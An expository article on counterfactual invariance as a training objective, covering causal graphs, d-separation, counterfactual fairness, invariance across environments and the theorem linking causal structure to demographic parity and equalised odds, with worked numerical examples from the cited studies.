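# Counterfactual invariance as a training objective for predictors that ignore a named confounder

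## Spurious associations, causal graphs and counterfactuals

A predictive model is counterfactually invariant to a variable if its output for each case would have been the same had that variable taken another value. The idea comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Machine-learning researchers use it to define precisely what it means for a model to ignore something, such as a job applicant's gender or the tone of a product review.

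The running example, from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), is a model that reads a product review and predicts how many helpful votes it will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. The analyst thinks it shouldn't, since a complaint can be as useful to a shopper as praise. Informally, a spurious correlation is a dependence of this kind, on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. Spuriousness is therefore partly a judgement about what the model is for. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, and then sentiment does affect helpfulness, through the detail. The analyst decides whether the predictor may use that effect.

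X is the input (the text), Y is the label (the votes), f is the predictor, and Z is the variable that predictions should ignore (sentiment, for which the star rating can be a proxy). Z is called the *named confounder*, although it need not be a confounder in the usual statistical sense of a common cause of two other variables. Any common cause of Y and Z is a separate variable, U, which is usually unrecorded.

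Training pushes f towards sentiment whenever sentiment helps. The standard procedure looks for a predictor with low expected loss, or *risk*:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here P is the distribution of the training data and ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If favourable reviews collect more votes, for whatever reason, then a predictor that uses tone has lower risk than one that doesn't. Testing on held-out reviews doesn't reveal the problem, because they also come from P. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink is an excellent predictor in data that contains it, but it is no use in a clinic where the classifier is supposed to help the doctor decide which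 lesions are suspicious.

### Why leaving out Z does not help

The obvious remedy is to delete Z from the data. Fairness researchers know this as blindness or unawareness, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) already listed the way it fails: other features encode the deleted attribute redundantly. A line of algebra shows what happens. Under squared-error loss, the predictor with the lowest risk given the text alone is the conditional mean of Y, and

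$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_z P(Z=z \mid X=x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, Z=z].$$

A predictor that never sees the Z column still averages over the values of Z, using weights inferred from the text. For "Great shoes!", the weight on positive sentiment is close to one, so deleting the column changes almost nothing.

How much of Z survives in real text has to be measured. *Bias in Bios* (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies, then removed first names and other explicit gender indicators. On a sample balanced by occupation and gender, where guessing gets 50%, a simple word-count model still identified gender 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. So many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. Removing the explicit indicators narrowed the gaps in how often the classifiers correctly identified the occupation of men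 and women in the same job, with almost no loss of accuracy. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and the neural network put more weight on the word "women" than before.

Language models are much better at this. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names and added lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that fit Singaporean stereotypes of four ethnic groups and two genders. Across the models tested, F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) were 0.925–0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911–0.980 for gender. The researchers chose these markers to be recognisable, so the scores are little evidence of how well models could infer ethnicity or gender from ordinary résumés. The more informative result is that Gemini 3 Flash could combine clues from several lines to infer gender. It scored 0.474 with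 only the languages line, 0.774 once activities were added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

The languages line alone was enough to recover ethnicity, but deleting it is unlikely to solve the problem. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that the models still recovered the target group at a rate of 0.757 when the declared languages were the same for everyone. Deleting every proxy for Z would also delete much of X. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), the proxy was membership of a college's alumni network, with two historically Black institutions set against two predominantly White ones. A college is a legitimate thing to put on a résumé, and it may also indicate prestige or academic focus.

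### Causal graphs

Proxies in the text let f infer Z, but we need some causal vocabulary to explain why Z predicts Y.

A *structural causal model* describes how a set of variables gets its values. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that come from outside the model, the variables the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background. A deliberately crude model of the reviews could look like this, where each N is independent noise:

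- U is the type of product, book or clothing.
- Z ← g(U, N₁): sentiment depends on the type of product.
- X₁ ← h(Z, N₂): the adjectives depend on sentiment.
- X₂ ← N₃: the substance of the review (sizing, wear) varies independently.
- Y ← k(X₂, U, N₄): votes depend on the substance and on the type of product.

The text X consists of X₁ and X₂. If we draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it helps determine, we get U → Z → X₁, U → Y and X₂ → Y. This is a *directed acyclic graph*, which means that every connection has a direction and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Once training has fixed f, we can add the prediction f(X) to the graph as a variable, with arrows into it only from X.

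This model has no arrow from sentiment or adjectives to votes, but both predict votes because they share a cause with them, which is called *confounding*. In Veitch and colleagues' example, people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, so books get both warmer reviews and more "helpful" votes.

*Selection* can produce an association between variables that share no cause. Suppose a dataset of film reviews has genre as Z and the rating as Y, and half the films in every genre are excellent. The data are then restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only the excellent horror films get that many, while every romantic comedy does, then all the horror films in the sample are excellent but only half the romantic comedies are. The sampling rule has created an association between genre and quality that does not exist among films in general.

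Selection works through a *collider*, a variable that two others both cause. Judea Pearl gives an example in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*. A graduate school admits people who have either high grades or exceptional musical talent. Even if the two are unrelated in the population, they correlate negatively among the school's students, because a student with poor grades was probably admitted for musical talent. Text can also be a collider. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, then genre and rating are correlated among reviews that contain his name. A predictor takes the text as its input, so it always conditions on that collider.

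*D-separation* is the rule for reading such facts off a graph. Take a path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a set S of variables whose values are known. S blocks the path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain (i → m → j) or a fork (i ← m → j) whose middle variable m is in S;
- the path contains a collider (i → m ← j), and neither m nor anything downstream of m is in S.

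If a set of variables S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given S in almost all such distributions. In Pearl's example of a garden, the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, and either one wets the pavement. Rain and sprinkler are independent given the season. They become dependent if we also know that the pavement is wet, because ruling out rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

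In the review example, the rule explains why deleting Z from the inputs fails. The adjectives are connected to the votes along the path X₁ ← Z ← U → Y. Conditioning on Z would block this path, because Z is in the middle of a chain. Without Z as an input, the predictor doesn't condition on it, so the path stays open and the adjectives still predict votes. Including Z would make the adjectives redundant, but the prediction would then depend directly on Z.

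### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into that variable. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on may infer that the season is dry, but not if they have just turned it on themselves. An intervention is written do(Z = z) to distinguish it from ordinary conditioning on Z = z. In the model above, a favourable review is more likely to be about a book and so gets more votes on average, but setting the tone by intervention does not change the votes.

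A *counterfactual* concerns a case that has already happened. For example, if a customer wrote "Great shoes! They run half a size small," we can ask what the review would have been if the sentiment had been negative. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps.

1. Abduction: use what was observed to update beliefs about the background variables. The product is clothing, the customer opens with a verdict, and the sizing is off.
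2. Action: set Z to negative and discard the function that normally determines it.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated background.

The counterfactual input X(z) might be "Bad shoes! They run half a size small." Counterfactual invariance requires f to give the same output for X(z) as for the original input.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, distinguish interventions, which apply to the whole population, from counterfactuals, which apply only to the units compatible with what was observed. Pearl uses a drug trial to show that knowing the effect of every intervention is not enough to determine the counterfactuals. In the trial, half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. Two models fit this result, and in both, a fair coin c represents each patient's hidden background.

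| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treated | recovers | dies |
| Model 1, untreated | recovers | dies |
| Model 2, treated | recovers | dies |
| Model 2, untreated | dies | recovers |

The two models agree on all observational data and on the result of every experiment. But for a patient who had the treatment and died, so that c = 1, the probability that the patient would have recovered without it is zero in the first model and one in the second.

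If sentiment replaces treatment and a verdict of "helpful" replaces death, the table describes two predictors. Both call half of all reviews helpful, whichever tone an intervention imposes. Comparing these averages would not reveal that one predictor ignores tone while the other reverses its verdict on every review when the tone changes. The résumé experiment shows a milder case. Tan and colleagues had models score 41 versions of the same résumé. The best- and worst-placed demographic groups differed by only about 6 percentage points, on average across models, in how often one of their versions reached the top score. If the added lines had made no difference, all the versions would have tied and every group would have reached the top for every job, but the average rate was about 30%.

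Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three layers of causal knowledge (seeing, doing and imagining) and prove that data from one layer almost never suffice to answer questions at a higher one. Counterfactual invariance belongs to the highest layer, while a dataset of reviews contains only observations, which belong to the lowest. Any method that uses the reviews to establish counterfactual invariance must therefore add assumptions, usually stated as a causal graph.

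### Stress tests, shifts and penalties

A *stress test* evaluates a predictor on designed inputs instead of a random held-out sample. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Shifted tests measure performance on data from a different distribution. Contrastive tests edit individual inputs and check whether the output changes, as in the shoe example.

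Contrastive tests come closest to the counterfactual, but editing a text only approximates it. *Bias in Bios* removed first names and swapped the other gender indicators, which changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the model. The paper specifies that this test shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words. It does not show what the classifier would predict if the person were of another gender, since much else in the biography might also have changed. Similarly, a shoe buyer who was disappointed would probably have changed more of the review than one adjective.

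*Distribution shift* means that the data a predictor is used on follow a different distribution from P. If books are rare in the training data and common in deployment, the link between sentiment and votes changes even though people read reviews the same way as before. In one of the training sets that Veitch and colleagues built, tone and label (both binary) agreed in 30% of cases. A rule that always guesses the label opposite to the tone is right 70% of the time on that set, but 20% of the time on data where tone and label agree in 80% of cases.

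A predictor's held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do on data unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on people from the mostly British training population. Some did far better than others on people from outside that population, and performance in the two groups was only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135. Low risk on the training population therefore did not determine which predictor to choose.

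A *training penalty* is a way of narrowing that choice. It adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$R_P(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(f), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The penalty grows with the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to reduce that behaviour. If λ is very large, training can produce a predictor that returns the same answer for every review, which ignores sentiment perfectly but is useless. The natural penalty would be the difference between f(X(z)) and f(X(z')), averaged over reviews, but nobody can compute it from ordinary data, which contain each review only in the tone its author chose. A usable penalty has to rely on some relation between f(X), Z and perhaps Y that can be measured in the recorded reviews.

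## The definition of counterfactual invariance, 2017 to 2021

### Counterfactual fairness

An early formal version of the requirement came from research on fairness, where Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with attributes X = x and Z = z,

$$P(\hat Y(z)=y \mid X=x, Z=z) = P(\hat Y(z')=y \mid X=x, Z=z)$$

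for every y and every other value z'. Ŷ(z') is the prediction the person would have received had Z been z'. Both sides condition on the same observed facts, so the formula compares a person's actual situation with a counterfactual one. It does not compare that person with somebody else who has a different Z.

One of their examples is a car insurer that predicts accidents (Y) from the colour of the car (X). Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With D for aggressiveness, a linear version is X = αZ + βD and Y = γD. Regressing Y on colour alone gives a prediction λX with λ ≠ 0, so a change of group shifts the prediction by λα(z' − z). Regressing on colour and group together gives

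$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}Z = \gamma D,$$

which is the same whatever the driver's group. This predictor has to use Z in order to cancel the influence of Z on X.

The cancellation works only because Z does not affect the label. In another example from the same paper, race (Z) affects which neighbourhood (X) people live in, and heavier policing of some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. The label is then Y = γD + θX, where D is now the other causes of arrest. A regression on X and Z reproduces Y exactly, including the effect of race through neighbourhood.

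A safer method is to predict only from variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly, because any function of such variables is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find such variables and try them on survey data from 21,790 American law students. The task is to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam, with race and sex as Z.

- **Observed variables.** This needs the fewest assumptions, but here it yields nothing, because the researchers believed that race and sex had influenced both the earlier grades and the exam scores.
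- **Inferred latent variables.** They postulated a quantity called knowledge, independent of race and sex, that affects all the scores. They inferred it for each student and predicted from it.
- **Residuals.** They predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex alone, subtracted these predictions from the real scores, and used what was left. This assumes that race and sex simply add to or subtract from a score.

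The root mean squared error was 0.873 with all the variables, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with residuals and 0.929 with inferred knowledge. The last two predictors, which were the fair ones, therefore had errors 5–6% larger than the predictor that used all the variables. To check the ordinary predictors for unfairness, the researchers simulated counterfactual students from their own knowledge model, so the check depends on that model being accurate. They concede that even experiments could not fully test it.

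### The definition for predictors

Veitch and colleagues apply the idea to any variable an analyst wants a predictor to ignore. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z, z'.$$

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Unlike the insurer's regression, f takes only X as its input. The definition doesn't require specifying the functions that turn a customer's sentiment into words, which would be infeasible for text. It doesn't involve the label either, so a predictor that gives every review the same score satisfies it. Accuracy is therefore still needed as a criterion for choosing among the invariant predictors.

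The definition also rules out indirect effects, so f may not depend on the length of a review if enthusiasm made it longer. Kusner and colleagues give a variant that lets analysts permit some effects. Their example comes from admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when women tended to apply for more competitive courses. An analyst who regards the choice of course as legitimate can hold it at its actual value while changing the applicant's gender.

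### The part of the input that Z does not affect

In the crude model of the reviews, sentiment determined the adjectives X₁ but not the substance X₂, so any function of X₂ was invariant. Real text is not divided this way, and the unaffected part of an input need not be a separate piece of it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a small example in which X = 2Z + N, where Z and N are independent and each is 0 or 1. Changing Z always changes X, but it never changes whether X is odd or even. A function f is therefore invariant exactly when f(0) = f(2) and f(1) = f(3), which means it depends only on the parity of X.

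Veitch and colleagues write X_Z^⊥ for the part of X that Z does not affect. They prove that if Z is discrete, there is a variable X_Z^⊥, computable from X, such that f is counterfactually invariant if and only if f(X) is a function of X_Z^⊥.

1. Imagine that each review comes with a list of all its possible versions, one X(z) for each value of Z. The actual value of Z selects the version that we observe.
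2. If f is invariant, it gives the same output for every version on the list. So f(X) depends on the list but not on which version Z selected. Discreteness matters here because each pair of values may have its own exceptions of probability zero, and countably many such sets still have total probability zero.
3. Conversely, if f(X) depends only on the list, then selecting another version leaves it unchanged, and f is invariant. This step takes for granted that every value of Z was possible for each list. If only one tone could ever have occurred, the observed reviews would put no constraint on f for the other versions.
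4. The output f(X) is also, trivially, a function of the observed text. An invariant predictor can therefore use only information that is present both in the observed text and in the list, and X_Z^⊥ is a variable that carries exactly this shared information.

In the parity example, the list is (N, N + 2). The observed X and the list both determine N, but only X also determines Z, so the information they share is N, the parity of X. For the shoe review, the list might be "Great shoes! They run half a size small" and the same text with "Bad" in place of "Great". Both versions contain the remark about sizing.

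Someone with the whole list could build an invariant predictor directly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that averages the predictions for the actual and counterfactual inputs, weighting each by the probability of its value of the protected attribute. The average is the same whichever input is the actual one. The lemma is still useful without the list, because X_Z^⊥ can be drawn in a causal graph as a variable with no arrow from Z. An analyst can then work out how X_Z^⊥ relates to Z and Y without knowing what it consists of.

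However, X_Z^⊥ may contain nothing useful. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, the only invariant functions in almost every causal model with a given graph are functions of variables that Z does not affect, which Kusner and colleagues' recipe already supplies. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions remain. The parity example is an exception, but a slight change to the model removes it. If changing Z moves X from 0 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2 in even one case in a million, then f(0) must also equal f(3), so all four outputs must be equal.

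How much this result limits text predictors depends on how finely the graph divides the input. If the review is a single variable that sentiment affects, only constant predictors are invariant in almost every model. If the graph has a separate variable for substance, with no arrow from sentiment, every function of that variable is invariant in every model with that graph. A useful, exactly invariant predictor therefore requires the assumption that sentiment does not affect some part of the text at all, which seems plausible for what a review says about the fit of a shoe but less plausible for what an angry customer chooses to mention.

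### Equality in each case and equality in distribution

Quinzan and colleagues use a weaker condition, here called *distributional counterfactual invariance*. They choose a set of observed variables W and require

$$P(\hat Y(z)=y \mid W=w) = P(\hat Y(z')=y \mid W=w)$$

for all z and z' and almost all w. Several different backgrounds can usually explain the same observations, and the researchers consider a comparison for each single background too fine-grained for their purposes. The strength of the condition depends on W. If W is empty, the condition only compares interventions on the whole population.

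Fawkes and Evans, whose version also conditions on the actual value of Z, show how much can slip through. Their example has the same structure as the second model in the drug-trial table. Let Z and N be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let

$$Y = Z \oplus N,$$

where ⊕ is "exclusive or": Y is 1 if exactly one of Z and N is 1. Here Y stands for any outcome, including a prediction. Setting Z to 0 gives Y(0) = N, and setting it to 1 gives Y(1) = 1 − N. Both are fair coin flips, and they remain so given the actual Z and any other variables generated independently. Every distribution in the condition therefore matches, yet P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 0.

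*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar with negation to show that a label can depend on a word that doesn't predict it on its own. "The pizza was great" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing" are both favourable. If half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, the adjective alone gives no information about the sentiment, but replacing "great" with "disappointing" always reverses it.

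In the exclusive-or example, the two distributions no longer match once W includes the outcome. If Z = 0 and Y = 1, then N must be 1, so Y(0) is certainly 1 and Y(1) is certainly 0. Fawkes and Evans show that equality in each case implies equality in distribution for any W, while the converse holds in general only if W contains the outcome.

For a predictor f(X), it is enough that W contains X. Given X = x, the actual prediction is f(x) with probability one. If the counterfactual prediction has the same distribution, it must also be f(x) with probability one, which is the 2021 definition. Counterfactual fairness conditions on X, so Fawkes and Evans conclude that the definitions of Kusner and colleagues and of Veitch and colleagues are equivalent. Kusner and colleagues had considered requiring equality in each case but preferred equality in distribution, partly because they were unsure whether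 a predictor that adds independent random noise to its output should count as unfair.

The equivalence depends on keeping a person's background fixed when Z changes. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their main example, a student's coursework depends on gender, underlying ability and chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. To form the counterfactual, they recover the student's ability, change the gender and redraw the chance events at random. Fairness then means that, among students of equal ability, predictions have the same distribution for each gender. A particular student's prediction could still change if only gender changed and the neighbour stayed just as distracting, so a predictor can meet this version without meeting the 2021 definition. Whether such a change is acceptable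 depends on whether the chance events belong to the person or to the circumstances.

### Invariance across environments

Machine-learning researchers also use "invariance" for a property that involves no counterfactuals. It concerns several *environments*, datasets that record the same variables in different settings, such as different hospitals or countries.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests which sets of variables have this stable relation to Y in every environment and keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. They note that the method does not require knowing how one unit's outcomes in different environments are related, as a counterfactual question would.

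*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to inputs such as images, where the causes are not separate columns in a table. In its example, the background in photographs of cows is green pasture 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. The varying percentage suggests that the background is unreliable. The method learns a representation Φ(X) such that the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average of Y given Φ(X) is the same across environments.

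Their worked example has two inputs:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The environments differ in σ². A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.909 when σ² = 10 and 0.952 when σ² = 20. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments, so X₁ is the invariant choice.

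Invariant risk minimisation can accept a predictor that is not counterfactually invariant and rule out one that is. Suppose that X₁ in the example above is the sum of Z and independent noise. Changing Z then shifts X₁, Y and X₂ by the same amount. A predictor that uses X₁ alone satisfies invariant risk minimisation, but it changes with Z, so it is not counterfactually invariant. The difference X₂ − X₁ does not change with Z, so a predictor based on it is counterfactually invariant. But its best weight for predicting Y is again σ²/(σ² + 1), which varies between environments, so invariant risk minimisation rules it out.

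The two approaches also need different data. Counterfactual invariance can use a single dataset if it records Z and the analyst can defend a causal graph. The environment methods need several datasets but no record of Z. An environment label can't simply replace Z, however. Veitch and colleagues give the example of reviews from different websites, where Z is the review score. There is no reason to require the same prediction if a review had appeared on another site, because the reviewer might well have written it differently there.

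Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, connect counterfactual invariance to invariance across environments for cases in which nobody has recorded Z. They discuss a system for detecting eye disease from retinal photographs, whose performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, possibly because of lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. They keep the 2021 definition as the goal and find that whether environment methods achieve it depends on the causal structure. They also note that notions of invariance across environments often contradict one another, and that none of the methods consistently beats ordinary training on real-world benchmarks.

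## Which independences each causal graph implies

A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect. If a causal graph implies that this part is independent of Z, or independent of Z given Y, then the output of every invariant predictor is independent of Z in the same way. This independence signature involves no counterfactuals, so anyone who has f(X), Y and Z for a sample of cases can test for it. The signature is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

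### Two directions of causation

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts:

- X_Z^⊥, which Z does not affect, but which may be a cause or an effect of Y;
- X_Y^⊥, which Z may affect, but which is neither a cause nor an effect of Y;
- X_Y∧Z, which has a causal link with both.

As with X_Z^⊥ alone, the analyst needs to know only which arrows connect the parts with Y and Z, not which words belong to each part.

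In *causal-direction* data, the input causes the label, as with helpful votes, which shoppers cast after reading a review. The arrows are X_Z^⊥ → Y, Z → X_Y^⊥ and Z → X_Y∧Z → Y. In a shoe review, X_Z^⊥ could be the remark about sizing, X_Y^⊥ could be the choice between "great" and "bad", and X_Y∧Z could be the extra detail that enthusiastic customers add and shoppers find useful.

In *anti-causal* data, the label causes the input. Suppose a predictor should infer a reviewer's star rating (Y) from the text of a film review and ignore the film's genre (Z). The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the arrows are Y → X_Z^⊥, Z → X_Y^⊥ and Y → X_Y∧Z ← Z. The phrase "a waste of two hours" depends on the opinion, and "haunted house" depends on the genre. Adam Sandler's name, the collider in the earlier example, depends on both. A predictor fails the stress test if replacing "Adam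 Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the predicted rating.

The direction depends on the label as well as the text. Veitch and colleagues use the same Amazon reviews for tasks in both directions. Predicting votes is causal-direction, while predicting whether the product has a "Clothing" tag is anti-causal, because the product determines what the customer writes about. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a medical example of each. Pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray, so diagnosing pneumonia from the image is anti-causal. Predicting cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors is causal-direction.

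Both graphs also contain a non-causal association between Y and Z. Confounding adds the path Y ← U → Z, and selection adds Y → R ← Z, where R records whether a case enters the dataset. All the available data therefore have R = 1.

### The signature theorem

Veitch and colleagues prove that every counterfactually invariant predictor has the following signature:

| Data | Source of the non-causal association | Signature |
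|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Causal-direction | Confounding only | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal-direction | Selection only, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

The proof checks whether the graph d-separates X_Z^⊥ from Z, since any independence that holds for X_Z^⊥ also holds for an invariant f(X).

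**Anti-causal data.** The only arrow at X_Z^⊥ comes from Y, so every path from X_Z^⊥ to Z begins X_Z^⊥ ← Y. Because this arrow points away from Y, Y can't be a collider on any of these paths, and conditioning on Y blocks them all, including X_Z^⊥ ← Y ← U → Z and X_Z^⊥ ← Y → R ← Z. Without conditioning on Y, these two paths are open, and an invariant predictor's output will usually be associated with Z. Sandler's name is also a collider, but this causes no problem here because the signature compares predictions across all reviews with a given rating, not just those that mention him.

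**Causal-direction data with confounding.** The only arrow connected to X_Z^⊥ points to Y. The paths from X_Z^⊥ to Z are X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z and X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z. Y is a collider on both paths, which blocks them unless we condition on Y, so f(X) is marginally independent of Z.

Suppose that half of all reviews have substance, whatever their tone or product, and that shoppers find a review helpful if it has substance or is about a book. Books account for 75% of favourable reviews and 25% of unfavourable ones. A predictor that detects substance is positive for 50% of reviews in either tone. But among the helpful reviews, it is positive for 57% of the favourable ones and 80% of the unfavourable ones. Unfavourable reviews are less likely to be about books, so a helpful one is more likely to have substance. A penalty on dependence given Y would therefore increase this predictor's loss, although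 it ignores tone.

**Causal-direction data with selection.** The path X_Z^⊥ → Y → R ← Z is open because R is a collider and the dataset conditions on it. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, since Y is the middle of a chain. But the path X_Z^⊥ → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z is open whether or not we condition on Y, because Y is a collider on this path and the dataset already conditions on R, which is downstream of Y.

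The assumption of a *purely spurious* association deals with this problem. Veitch and colleagues define it as

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z,$$

where ⊥ between variables means "is independent of". Once Z is known, only X_Z^⊥ helps to predict the label. If this is because X_Y∧Z has no effect on Y, the troublesome path disappears, and conditioning on Y blocks the one that remains.

The book example shows what happens without the assumption. Suppose shoppers find a review helpful if it has substance or is long, and enthusiasm makes 75% of favourable reviews long, compared with 25% of unfavourable ones. The arithmetic is the same as before, so a predictor of substance is again positive for 57% of helpful favourable reviews and 80% of helpful unfavourable ones. The sampling rule doesn't change these figures, because it depends only on tone and helpfulness, which the comparison holds fixed.

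The d-separation argument works only if there is no arrow from X_Y∧Z to Y, which is a slightly stronger condition than the equation. If length were an exact copy of tone, it would add no information once Z was known, so the equation would hold. But length would still affect the votes, and the signature would still fail.

The theorem does not cover causal-direction data with both confounding and selection. In such data, conditioning on R opens the path X_Z^⊥ → Y ← U → Z, and conditioning on Y as well leaves it open. A dataset of the reviews with the most votes, for products that influence both tone and votes, would have this structure.

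### A good predictor that fails the marginal test

The two signatures are not interchangeable. Take an anti-causal dataset in which Y and Z are binary and balanced and agree in 90% of cases. The text has a feature that Z does not affect, which matches Y 80% of the time whatever Z is, and f simply outputs this feature. Among cases with Y = 1, f is positive 80% of the time for either value of Z, and among cases with Y = 0, it is positive 20% of the time for either value. The conditional signature therefore holds exactly. But the overall rates of positive predictions are

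$$P(f=1 \mid Z=1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74,$$
$$P(f=1 \mid Z=0) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26.$$

The gap of 48 percentage points exists only because Y is more common when Z = 1. A marginal penalty would still penalize the gap, because it applies to any dependence between f(X) and Z.

When Y is binary, any predictor with the conditional signature satisfies

$$P(f=1 \mid Z=1) - P(f=1 \mid Z=0) = \big[P(Y=1 \mid Z=1) - P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)\big]\,\big[P(f=1 \mid Y=1) - P(f=1 \mid Y=0)\big].$$

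In the example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If Y and Z are associated, the first bracket is not zero, so the gap is zero only if the second bracket is zero, meaning the predictions carry no information about the label. A useful predictor of a binary label therefore can't have both signatures when the label is associated with Z.

If the predictor can use only the feature, a strong marginal penalty on this dataset could push it towards a constant prediction, since nothing else removes the gap. If the text also reveals Z, training could instead lower the predictions for cases with Z = 1 and raise them for cases with Z = 0, even when the feature is the same. This would equalise the two rates by making the predictor depend on Z, which the analyst wanted to prevent. Such offsetting may explain an odd result in Veitch and colleagues' experiments on anti-causal product reviews, where the marginal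 penalty made predictors more sensitive to swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Both signatures were already familiar in fairness research, where Z is a protected attribute. Independence between f(X) and Z is *demographic parity*, which means every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. Independence given Y is *equalised odds*, which means those rates are equal among people with the same true outcome. For predictors that output a score, Makar and D'Amour call the two conditions "independence" and "separation", and use "demographic parity" and "equalised odds" for the corresponding comparisons of average scores.

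Fairness researchers have long known that such criteria usually conflict. Under the theorem, the choice between them depends partly on the causal graph. Since counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute, it implies demographic parity in confounded causal-direction data and equalised odds in anti-causal data. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the fundamental notion and use the graph to choose which of the other criteria to enforce, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

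*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the correspondence to three common sources of bias.

- **Measurement error.** Race does not affect whether people commit crimes, but it affects whether the police report and prosecute them. The recorded label is then a collider between the true label and race, so a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity.
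- **Selection on the label.** People with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier people. In a dataset of test results, the fair predictor satisfies equalised odds.
- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has repayment data only for its own customers, whose financial records and protected attribute influenced their choice of bank. Here the corresponding criterion is *calibration*: Y is independent of Z given f(X).

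Invariance alone implies the other two criteria but not calibration. For example, a constant predictor is invariant, but conditioning on a constant changes nothing. It would therefore be calibrated only if Y and Z were independent, which the selection prevents. Calibration does hold for the best invariant estimate of the probability that Y = 1.

Anthis and Veitch tested the three cases on census income data, to which they added a simulated protected attribute and one bias at a time. They built the fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for the two values of Z. The differences between the two groups were:

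| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

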